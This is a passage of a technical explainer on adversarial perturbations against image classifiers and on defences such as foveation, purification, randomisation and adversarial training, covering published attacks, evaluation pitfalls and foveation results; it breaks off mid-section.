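# Defending Image Classifiers Against Adversarial Perturbations with Foveation, Generative Purification, Randomisation and Data Augmentation

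## How small image changes fool a classifier, and what these defences try to do

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "stop sign". In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that they could change the label by altering the picture so slightly that a person would see no difference. Such a change, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong label, is called an adversarial perturbation. Some defences alter the image before it is classified, by keeping only part of it sharp (foveation), rebuilding it with a generative model (purification) or transforming it at random (randomisation). Others widen the set of images used in training (data augmentation).

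### The perturbation and its budget

An attacker looks for a change δ to an image x that makes the classifier mislabel x + δ while a person would still give the correct label, y. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit by treating the human annotator as a second classifier whose answer must stay the same. Human judgement is hard to put into a formula, so most researchers instead cap the size of δ at a perturbation budget, ε. The budget has to be stated together with the way size is measured.

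The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation δ is the largest change to any one colour value. Digital images usually store red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value by up to 8 of the original 255 steps, about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An ℓ2 budget allows a large change in a few places or a tiny one everywhere.

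The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets allow different changes. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing all of them by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives an ℓ2 length of only 1 but exceeds the ℓ∞ budget many times over. So a defence that works under one budget may fail under the other.

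Neither norm measures what people see, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, though they use both. Some attacks do not follow a norm limit at all. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, give the example of the adversarial patch, a visible sticker-like pattern that covers a small area.

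### Three ways to find a perturbation

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights shows which way to adjust each weight. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows which way to adjust each pixel to raise the loss.

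The cheapest attack does this once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, θ the weights, and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel value, so every value moves by exactly ε. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered with ε = 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This ε allows a large change, though the digits stay legible.

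To explain why such a crude step works, Goodfellow and colleagues start from a purely linear score, w · x, where w holds one weight per pixel value. Adding δ changes the score by w · δ. If δ = ε · sign(w), every term of that sum is positive, so thousands of tiny changes all push the score the same way. The score moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, that is about 96m. Noise of the same size with random signs mostly cancels out, and typically moves the score by less than 2m if the weights are of similar size. Goodfellow and colleagues claim that real networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

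This explanation is still disputed, though the attack works whether or not it is correct. Carlini and Wagner found that the score of the attacker's chosen label rises almost linearly from an image to its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports contrary evidence. In its tests, the two images lay in different linear regions of the network, and the gradient-sign direction was markedly less linear than a random one. Both findings could be true, since the score can rise steadily along a line that crosses many linear regions.

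Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π pulls the result back inside the budget. For ℓ∞, that means clipping any value that differs from the original by more than ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start the search from a random point within the budget. They restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from ordinary networks and ones trained on adversarial images, both with usable gradients, so it does not automatically apply to a system that crops or denoises the image first.

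Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, rather than raising the loss within a fixed budget. It minimises the size of the change δ plus a constant c times a penalty, which is positive as long as another label outscores the target. A search over c finds the smallest value at which this works. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the attack succeeded on every image, with a mean ℓ∞ change of 0.013 for randomly chosen target labels. That is a little over 3/255, below the usual budget of 8/255.

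The attack is best known for breaking defensive distillation, a defence that retrains a network on its own softened outputs. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner showed that it had inflated the network's raw scores about a hundredfold, which made the gradient of the final output so small that the computer rounded it to zero. Earlier attacks then had no direction to move in, but an attack on the raw scores succeeded every time. Distillation did raise the mean ℓ2 change needed on CIFAR-10 from 0.33 to 0.60, but the change was still too small to see.

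### Accuracy with and without an attacker

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified images that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. This second figure is only an upper bound, because a better attack may lower it, as happened with distillation.

The usual yardstick for any defence is adversarial training, which means training the classifier on adversarial images generated as training goes along. Mądry and colleagues write it as a two-level problem:

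min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which finds the worst allowed change to each training image. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those worst cases, averaged over the data (the E). Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a version that used one-step images and needed less computation, and it reduced a maxout network's error on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. But when Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step images with a large budget, the networks learned to resist only those images and had no robustness to PGD.

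Training against PGD itself worked better. Their 2017 CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 against 20 steps of PGD. Later adversarially trained models have done much better, but this result still illustrates the drawbacks of the method. The same design trained normally reached 95.2% on clean images, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. Generating each training batch also took seven extra gradient computations. A defence that changes only the input and not the classifier would avoid this extra training computation, which is a large part of the appeal of the methods described here.

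### What the attacker knows

A robust accuracy figure also depends on what the attacker knows. The weakest is the unaware attacker, who attacks the bare classifier without knowing about the defence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) calls this attacker a "zero-knowledge adversary". It also describes an attacker who knows everything about the defence, and one who knows the type of defence and how its designers trained it, but not the trained parameters.

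Black-box attackers have no access to the model's weights. Some query the system and learn from its answers, which may be confidence scores or only labels. Others train a substitute model to imitate the target, use gradients to attack the substitute, and rely on the resulting images also fooling the target, a property known as transferability. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, describe such an attack by Papernot and colleagues on commercial classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. The attackers saw only output labels, and the three systems misclassified between 84% and 96% of the images made using the substitute.

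A white-box attacker knows the classifier's weights and the defence, but cannot predict the random draws that a randomised defence makes at test time.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network shows how much this matters. The classifier and the budget are the same in every row.

| Where the attacker computed the perturbation | PGD steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 87.3% |
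| On a normally trained copy | 7 | 86.0% |
| On a separate copy, also adversarially trained | 7 | 64.2% |
| On the network itself (white-box) | 7 | 50.0% |
| On the network itself (white-box) | 20 | 45.8% |

An attacker who is unaware of the special training and works on an ordinary copy of the network barely reduces the defended network's accuracy. Reporting only this result would make the defence look nearly perfect. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says that tests using attacks not adapted to the defence are "of very limited utility", and that there is no justification for studying an attacker who does not know the defence exists.

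Published results are hard to compare for the same reason. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) surveyed attacks on image classifiers and found that researchers had rarely formalised what their attackers knew. The survey confirms that information about the attacked model helps attackers greatly. It also suggests that transferring an attack from one model to another may be easier than previously thought.

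### Changing the image or changing the classifier

Foveation, purification and random transformation share one structure. Take a trained classifier f and put a preprocessor g in front of it, so that the defended system computes

f(g(x))

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses this notation with the condition that g(x) ≈ x, meaning that the preprocessor should return roughly the image it received. In foveation, g crops the image to one region or blurs everything except the area around a chosen point. In purification, g is a generative model that produces a cleaned version of the image. A randomising g might resize the image by a random amount and pad the edges. Cropping meets the condition only loosely, since it can remove most of the pixels, but the aim is still to keep whatever makes the image recognisable as, say, a dog.

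In all three, g is meant to disrupt the perturbation while keeping the object recognisable. The linear argument gives some reason to expect this. A perturbation depends on thousands of small changes, each aligned with the classifier's gradient at its pixel. Moving a dog three pixels to the left leaves it recognisable, but shifting the image, resampling it or redrawing its fine texture puts many of those changes out of alignment, so their effects cancel as random noise does.

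The combination f(g(x)) is itself a classifier, so an attacker who knows g can look for a perturbation that still fools f after g is applied, and nothing in the argument above rules one out. JPEG compression is an early example of g. Akhtar and Mian report that it largely reversed the damage done by one-step perturbations, but that other researchers then produced adversarial images that survive it. They also report that heavy compression lowers accuracy on clean images, while light compression often leaves the perturbation in place. Any g faces some version of this trade-off. Some preprocessors also block or scramble the gradient while adversarial images still exist, a problem known as obfuscated gradients. PGD can then fail for much the same reason that older attacks failed on distillation.

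Data augmentation instead changes the classifier f, by adding altered or generated images to the training set. At test time the picture reaches the classifier unaltered, so an attacker has no transformation g to work around, and the gradients stay usable. Adversarial training is in this sense augmentation with worst-case images. Random noise gave little or no protection when Goodfellow and colleagues added it to training digits at the same maximum size as the adversarial changes. Error on one-step adversarial images was 86.2% with one type of noise and 90.4% with another, compared with 89.4% without noise. Random noise almost never points in the damaging direction, so the network learns little about resisting changes that do.

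In their 2018 survey, Akhtar and Mian instead sorted defences by whether they modify the training or input, modify the network itself, or add an external model. They put foveation in the first group, along with random resizing and padding, and data augmentation, which they judged to help "only slightly". Defences based on generative adversarial networks (GANs, in which one network learns to produce images or perturbations that a second network evaluates) went in the third group. One kind trained the classifier against a network that generates perturbations, which is close to adversarial training, and the other used a generator to repair the incoming image, which is purification. The grouping is reasonable for a survey of the whole field, but it separates foveation from purification, although both have the structure f(g(x)) and the same weakness to an attacker who knows g.

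Foveation's positive results came from tests against the one-step attack and the original 2013 method, and Akhtar and Mian wrote in their survey that it was "yet to demonstrate its effectiveness against more powerful attacks". They also argued that anyone proposing a defence should estimate how well it holds up against the obvious countermeasures, since attackers had so often beaten defended models by designing new attacks for them.

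## How a defence is tested against an attacker who knows it

A preprocessor can raise accuracy under PGD by making the perturbations harmless or merely by obfuscating the gradient, and PGD alone cannot distinguish the two. To find out which has happened, researchers design an adaptive attack for that particular defence once its details are final.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, which makes it impractical for large ones. Researchers therefore rely on attacks, which give only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

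### Obfuscated gradients and how attackers get round them

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways a defence's design can obfuscate its gradients, and an attack for each.

**Shattered gradients.** Some defences include a step with no useful derivative. If g rounds every colour value to one of ten levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves g's output the same, so the gradient is zero. Buckman and colleagues' thermometer encoding has the same effect. It replaces each colour value with a row of binary digits, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break up the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial images.

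Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, deals with such steps. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which produces the network's output, and a backward pass, which works back from the loss to the pixels. BPDA runs the real defence on the forward pass. On the backward pass it swaps the awkward step for a smooth function that behaves similarly. When g(x) ≈ x, the easiest substitute is the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged. Its derivative is 1, so at the current image x̂

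∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ₓ f(x), evaluated at x = g(x̂)

The attacker puts the current image through the defence, works out which change to the cleaned image would most increase the classifier's error, and makes that change to the uncleaned image. Each step goes in a slightly wrong direction, so the attack often needs more steps, but the steps are accurate enough on average for the attack to work.

The real defence has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both directions, the attack was useless against one defence and many times weaker against another. If the substitute is the identity, using it in both directions means attacking the classifier without its defence. Their substitute for thermometer encoding turned each on/off step into a ramp. Buckman and colleagues' own attack had left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about the usual 8/255), and BPDA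 reduced this to 0%.

**Stochastic gradients.** When a defence makes random choices, the gradient through one draw is correct for that draw and may be wrong for the next. PGD then follows directions that keep changing. The remedy is expectation over transformation, or EOT, which attacks the average behaviour of the defence. If t is a transformation drawn at random, then

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

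The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, which the attacker estimates from n fresh draws at each step.

Stochastic activation pruning is a defence that randomly switches off some of a network's internal units. Its designers had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. EOT, averaging ten gradients, reduced its accuracy to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031. Because a random classifier sometimes gives a wrong answer even without an attack, Athalye and colleagues also ran a stricter test that counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy at ε = 0.031 was still below 10%.

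**Vanishing and exploding gradients.** Some defences run a long loop, for example to search for a clean image that resembles the input. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by one factor for each step. A hundred steps would shrink the gradient to about 0.00003 of its size if every factor were 0.9, and enlarge it almost 14,000 times if every factor were 1.1.

Reparameterisation lets the attacker avoid differentiating through the loop in g. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. For example, if g replaces each input with the nearest image a generative model can produce, the attacker can use that model as h and search over its inputs z, keeping h(z) within the perturbation budget around the original image. The gradient then passes only through f and h.

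This method is exact only if g leaves such images unchanged. Defence-GAN does not, because its search for the nearest image is imperfect, so the attackers used BPDA instead.

### A worked example of random transformations

A small linear example shows why an attack aimed at several transformations at once can work, and when it fails. The classifier adds up 100 pixel values, each with a weight of +1 or −1. The correct label leads by 1, and the attacker may change each pixel by ε = 0.03. Shifting every pixel according to the sign of its weight moves the score by 100 × 0.03 = 3.0, three times the change needed to erase that lead.

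Now suppose the defence first transforms the image at random. Shifting the image sideways, for instance, multiplies each pixel by a weight that previously applied to its neighbour, so the attacker faces a different pattern of plus and minus signs. Assume that the patterns for different transformations are unrelated and that the margin on the clean image is 1 under all of them. A perturbation aimed at one transformation moves the score by 3.0 under that transformation. Under any other, about half its changes help the attacker and half hurt, so the score moves by about 0, give or take 0.3.

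An attacker who targets three transformations at once can change each pixel in the direction of the majority sign. The three signs agree at about a quarter of the pixels and split two to one at the rest, so on average the majority matches any one transformation at 75 pixels and opposes it at 25. This moves that transformation's score by 50 × 0.03 = 1.5, which still exceeds the margin. With nine transformations, the majority matches any one of them at only about 64 pixels, and the score moves by about 0.8. This average is below the margin, but the scatter is about 0.3, so a few of the nine scores will still move by more than the margin.

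In this example, a large enough set of transformations defeats EOT because no single perturbation within the budget works against most of them. But real transformations are related, which helps the attacker. Shifting an image by two pixels, for example, has much the same effect as shifting it by three. If each transformation keeps 80 of the 100 signs of a common pattern, a perturbation aimed at that pattern moves the score by (80 − 20) × 0.03 = 1.8 under every transformation, however many there are.

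A defender cannot easily choose unrelated transformations either. The example assumed a clean margin of 1 under all of them, but a real classifier has to recognise the dog after each one, and it is hard to see how it could if the transformations had nothing in common.

### The 2018 test of nine defences

To see how common obfuscated gradients were, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. One of these was a method for detecting adversarial images, which its inventors had not presented as a defence. Athalye and colleagues attacked each one using the data and the type and size of perturbation for which its designers had claimed robustness.

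They ran each attack for between 100 and 10,000 steps of gradient descent, as many as it needed to converge. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST they attacked the whole test set and counted any wrong label as a success. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they attacked 1,000 random images and counted a success only if the classifier gave a specific wrong label, chosen at random. This is harder, but it prevents a mix-up between two similar dog breeds from counting as a success.

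Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks completely broke six of these, including the purifier PixelDefend and two defences that transform the input at random, and partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN.

The other two defences did not rely on obfuscated gradients. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. The other defence, a variant of adversarial training, kept about 15% at ε = 0.015, where Mądry and colleagues' version keeps over 70%. The attackers could not reduce either defence's accuracy below what its designers had claimed.

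Adding a defence could also make adversarial training less effective. Buckman and colleagues combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The network had trained on images from a weak attack, so it did not learn to resist the stronger one.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues also listed five results that suggest a defence is hiding its gradients:

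- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. With full knowledge of the model, many steps should always do at least as well as one, so the iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. With no limit the attacker could replace the dog with a picture of a cat, so success should reach 100%.
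- Random guessing within the budget, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial images where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign, a transferred attack working better than a white-box one, before anyone had broken it. Perturbations computed on a separate adversarially trained network cut its accuracy to 67%, while its designers' white-box attack left it at 80%.

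All five are signs that an attack is working badly. If none appears, the attack may still be failing in some other way. The published paper warns that the list may not cover every case. A copy on Carlini's website lists only four signs and makes the stronger claim that every gradient-masking defence the three researchers knew of showed at least one.

Other researchers nevertheless began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They studied Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or internal signals and learns during adversarial training how much to add. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

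Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard network, on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise, and attacked it at ε = 4/255 with ten steps of PGD and five restarts. For EOT, they averaged 25 gradients at each step.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 78.1% | 50.9% | not needed |
| Adversarial training plus noise in the weights | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

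Under ordinary PGD, the noise appears to raise accuracy by almost ten points, but with EOT added to the attack, it lowers accuracy by more than six. The other four versions of the noise they tried on this network also did worse than no noise, as did three versions on DeiT-S, which has a quite different design. Ten steps is a fairly weak attack, so the true accuracy of all these networks is probably lower still, but the comparison between them is fair. They recommend adding EOT to the checklist and warn that the checklist may still miss some cases.

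### Adaptive attacks that are not adaptive enough

By 2020 most researchers had accepted that they should test new defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that almost no new defences were tested this way in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by the time they wrote. They then picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and got round them all.

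They needed no new techniques for this. The designers had often reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without working out what attack their own defence required. Three of the thirteen defences, all tested on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, illustrate the problem. k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Mixup inference blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the resulting scores. ME-Net deletes random pixels and rebuilds the picture from the rest.

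| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' attacks | Accuracy under the new attack | What the new attack did |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Estimated the slope from 20,000 random perturbations at each step |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Computed gradients through the blending at every step |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% | Combined BPDA with EOT over 40 random deletions |
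| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | The same |

The failures had different causes. In k-winners-take-all, a minute change to the image can alter which signals are largest, so the loss jumps about. The gradient is therefore valid only in a tiny region, but the slope over a wider area was still informative. Mixup inference's designers had run PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, but averaging failed attacks rarely produces a good one. Tramèr and colleagues recommend averaging the gradients at each step instead. The underlying network scored 42.5% without Mixup inference, so the blending had added almost nothing.

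ME-Net's original evaluation used BPDA and restarted the attack several times to try to handle the randomness. Restarts do not help if each step still follows the gradient of a single random draw. ME-Net combined with adversarial training also had lower accuracy under attack than the same network with adversarial training alone, which reaches 40% or more. As with thermometer encoding, this is probably because the attack used in training was too weak.

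When Tramèr and colleagues attacked ME-Net's classifier without first deleting pixels and rebuilding the pictures, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, whereas normally trained networks usually fall to zero. They suggest that training on damaged and rebuilt pictures had made the classifier somewhat more robust.

An attack can also fail when the gradients are usable. One defence paired a classifier with a detector for each class, and rejected an image if the detector for the predicted class gave it a low score. The designers' attack was optimised partly to raise the scores of other classes' detectors, which did nothing to get the image accepted. An attack that targeted one wrong class at a time, and raised only that class's detector score, cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

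An attacker can also exploit a defence's randomness without gradients, by resubmitting an image until the classifier makes a mistake. Another of the thirteen defences mislabelled the same unmodified image 5% to 10% of the time because its random draws varied so much. The defender can reduce these errors by averaging more draws, but that makes every classification slower.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. They argue that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust, so surviving an existing attack is only a sanity check. This seems right for unusual defences, but designing an attack by hand takes a great deal of work, and the attack's quality depends on who designs it.

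### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a tool meant to test defences as well as possible without hand-tuning. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients.

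The two versions of PGD differ in the loss they try to raise. One uses the standard loss, which can produce zero gradients when a network's raw scores are very large, as happened with defensive distillation. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the raw score of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a hundred leaves the loss unchanged, because it scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 89.5% under the PGD version with the standard loss and 0% under the version with the new loss. AutoAttack uses a variant of the new loss aimed at particular wrong labels.

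Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For 48 of them, the measured accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. For the remaining model, it was within 0.03 points of the reported figure. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, a small drop compared with some of the others.

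For randomised defences, AutoAttack averages 20 gradients per step and omits FAB, whose adversarial images lie so close to the boundary between labels that a little randomness can make them fail. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than reported in all nine tests of these defences, by more than 10 points in seven.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, but it can miss weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues found that it only partly succeeded against two defences that they broke completely. AutoAttack left 18.5% accuracy on one k-winners-take-all network, while Tramèr and colleagues reduced a different one to 0.16%.

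Croce, Hein and others built RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, and AutoAttack became its standard test. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves and welcome adaptive attacks from outsiders, particularly when AutoAttack flags its own result as unreliable. They list the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each classifier. To make the results of one standard attack trustworthy, they accept only classifiers that meet three conditions.

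- The gradient with respect to the image must generally not be zero. Zero gradients call for BPDA or attacks without gradients, and BPDA needs a new substitute for each defence.
- The classifier must make no random choices. EOT may not be enough against those that do, and even the meaning of robust accuracy changes when the same image can get different labels.
- The classifier must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Computing gradients through one is very hard or very expensive.

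Croce and colleagues accept that randomisation, which they exclude, can improve robustness and allow provable guarantees, and they promise to relax the rules if reliable standard tests appear. RobustBench's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists the same three conditions. According to the project's website, the conditions exist because adaptive tests are very time-consuming and cannot be standardised.

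The rules exclude many of the defences that change the image before classification. Random resizing breaks the second rule, as does any purifier that adds random noise, and Defence-GAN's search breaks the third. A sharp crop at a fixed position could qualify, and so could a classifier that differs only in its training data.

Evidence on how well random or purifying defences work therefore comes from separate papers, each with its own attack. Small differences between their results mean little unless the attacks were equally strong. Likewise, when a paper compares such a defence with RobustBench entries, which were tested with AutoAttack, the new defence will look better than it is if the paper's own attack is weaker.

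## Foveation by cropping the image

The simplest way to foveate an image is to crop it. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (Luo, Boix et al., 2015) proposed this as a remedy for adversarial perturbations. The paper defines a foveation as a transformation T that selects one region of the image, discards the rest and resizes the region to fit the network. The resizing uses linear interpolation, so applying T to the sum of two images gives the same result as applying it to each and adding the outputs.

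They tested the idea on ImageNet with AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG, which were standard networks at the time. The evidence for Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation had come from MNIST and CIFAR, where the object always sits in the centre at the same scale. ImageNet photographs show objects at many sizes and positions, and networks trained on them learn to tolerate that variation.

### Why a crop might undo a perturbation

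If a network were linear everywhere, a perturbation δ would change the score by the same amount on every image. The change f(x + δ) − f(x) would equal f(δ), the score of the perturbation shown on its own. Luo and colleagues measured both and found them unrelated. Close to the original image, though, the score changed almost linearly as δ grew. They tested this by comparing f(x + δ) with the midpoint between f(x) and f(x + 2δ). The error was orders of magnitude smaller than when they assumed the network was linear everywhere.

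They also tested which part of a perturbation lowers accuracy most. They computed a perturbation for the whole image, then added only the part inside a human-drawn box around the object, or only the part outside it. The part on the object lowered accuracy almost as much as the full perturbation, while the part on the background left accuracy about 40 points higher. This pattern held both for Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 attack, which concentrates its changes on the object, and for the gradient-sign attack, which spreads them evenly, so the concentration of changes is probably not the full explanation.

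These tests led to their first hypothesis, that networks act locally linearly in the regions where they recognise an object and may act non-linearly elsewhere. They attribute this to rectified linear units, which pass positive signals unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A recognised object activates many of these units, and an active unit's output changes in proportion to small changes in its input.

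Their second hypothesis is that a network tolerates shifts and rescaling of objects but not of perturbations. The network learned this tolerance from objects in its training images, such as thousands of dogs in different places, and perturbations don't resemble those objects.

Together the hypotheses give a short derivation. Let w be the weights of the linear approximation near the image. Because T is linear, T(x + δ) = T(x) + T(δ), and so

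f(T(x + δ)) ≈ w · T(x) + w · T(δ)

The first term is the clean image's score after cropping, which should stay about the same, or rise if the crop removes distracting background. The second term is the perturbation's contribution. It shrinks because cropping and enlarging the image misalign many of the perturbation's changes with the weights they were designed to exploit.

Luo and colleagues checked this by measuring how much a crop changed the clean image's and the perturbation's contributions to the correct label's score. The perturbation's contribution changed more, as the second hypothesis predicts. But all of these results are for a perturbation that the attacker computed before the crop.

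### The crops and the controls

For each image they searched for the smallest perturbation that pushed the correct label out of the network's five highest-scoring labels. Accuracy in their results therefore means top-5 accuracy, which is more lenient than counting only the first guess. They then classified the perturbed image through several kinds of crop:

- The object crop uses the annotators' box. If the picture has several boxes, the system crops each and averages the scores.
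- The saliency crops are three regions around the most eye-catching places in the image, as judged by a model called SALICON. The system averages their scores.
- The ten standard crops are the four corners, the centre and the mirror images of these five. Each leaves out about 21% of the picture. A cheaper version uses three of the ten, chosen at random.

The object crop is an idealised case, since a deployed classifier has no human to draw the box. Even without an attack, it raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points, depending on the network.

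Cropping can also help for reasons unrelated to the perturbation. It removes clutter, and averaging over several crops improves most classifiers. To rule out clutter removal as the explanation, Luo and colleagues cropped the image to the object's bounding box and computed a new perturbation for the cropped image. They then either shifted the crop slightly, so that it lost part of the object and took in about 12% background, or pasted the perturbed object back into its photograph. Both changes add clutter, and a single shifted crop involves no averaging.

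The table shows top-5 accuracy under the 2013 attack.

| Where the attack was aimed | What the network saw | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Whole image | 78.4% | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| Whole image | Whole image | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Whole image | Object crop | 78.0% | 83.1% | 82.6% |
| Whole image | Three saliency crops | 70.8% | 78.8% | 81.6% |
| Object crop | Object crop | 1.8% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
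| Object crop | One shifted crop | 76.8% | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| Object crop | Object back in its photograph | 75.1% | 84.2% | 78.1% |

The controls support Luo and colleagues' explanation. A single shifted crop restored about as much accuracy as the object crop did, although it added background and involved no averaging. Averaging had a smaller effect. In a separate test with larger perturbations, accuracy was 5 to 9 points higher with ten standard crops than with three, and 2 to 5 points higher with ten shifted crops than with one.

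They describe the recovery as almost complete, with accuracy above 70% in every case. Accuracy did exceed 70% under the 2013 attack, but under the gradient-sign attack VGG recovered to only 68.6% with the object crop and 64.0% with a single shifted crop.

### How much the crop weakens the attack

The smallest perturbation is an easy test for a defence because the search for it stops as soon as the correct label drops out of the top five. A crop that weakens the perturbation even slightly can then bring the label back. The table above therefore shows that crops weaken perturbations but gives little information about how much.

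Accuracy at a fixed perturbation size is more informative. Luo and colleagues report that crops raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points at sizes a person could not see or could barely see. Their detailed figures are for an average change of 5.3 per pixel, apparently on the 0 to 255 scale, and they judged that perturbations became slightly visible at about 15. With the 2013 attack at 5.3, AlexNet scored 11.7% on the whole image, 54.0% with the object crop and 40.2% with three random standard crops. Across the three networks and both attacks, the crops listed above raised accuracy by 16 to 44 points. AlexNet scored 81.9% on clean images with the object crop, so the perturbation still lowered its accuracy by about 28 points.

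They also measured how much a perturbation must grow to succeed again after the crop. Their text gives a factor of about 5 for the 2013 attack and 5 to 8 for the gradient-sign attack, but their table lists 8.4 to 25.9 and 3.0 to 6.3 respectively. The factors leave out every image that the network got wrong after the crop. The factors also seem to describe enlarging the old perturbation, but an attacker who knows the crop can compute a new one.

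### When the attacker knows about the crop

Luo and colleagues say that accuracy recovers even if the attacker takes a foveation into account. Their fixed-budget results let us examine this claim more closely. Each row again gives top-5 accuracy under the 2013 attack, now at an average change of 5.3.

| Where the attack was aimed | What the network saw | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
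| Whole image | Whole image | 11.7% | 16.2% | 14.8% |
| Whole image | Object crop | 54.0% | 59.7% | 51.8% |
| Object crop | Object crop | 10.4% | 19.3% | 16.8% |
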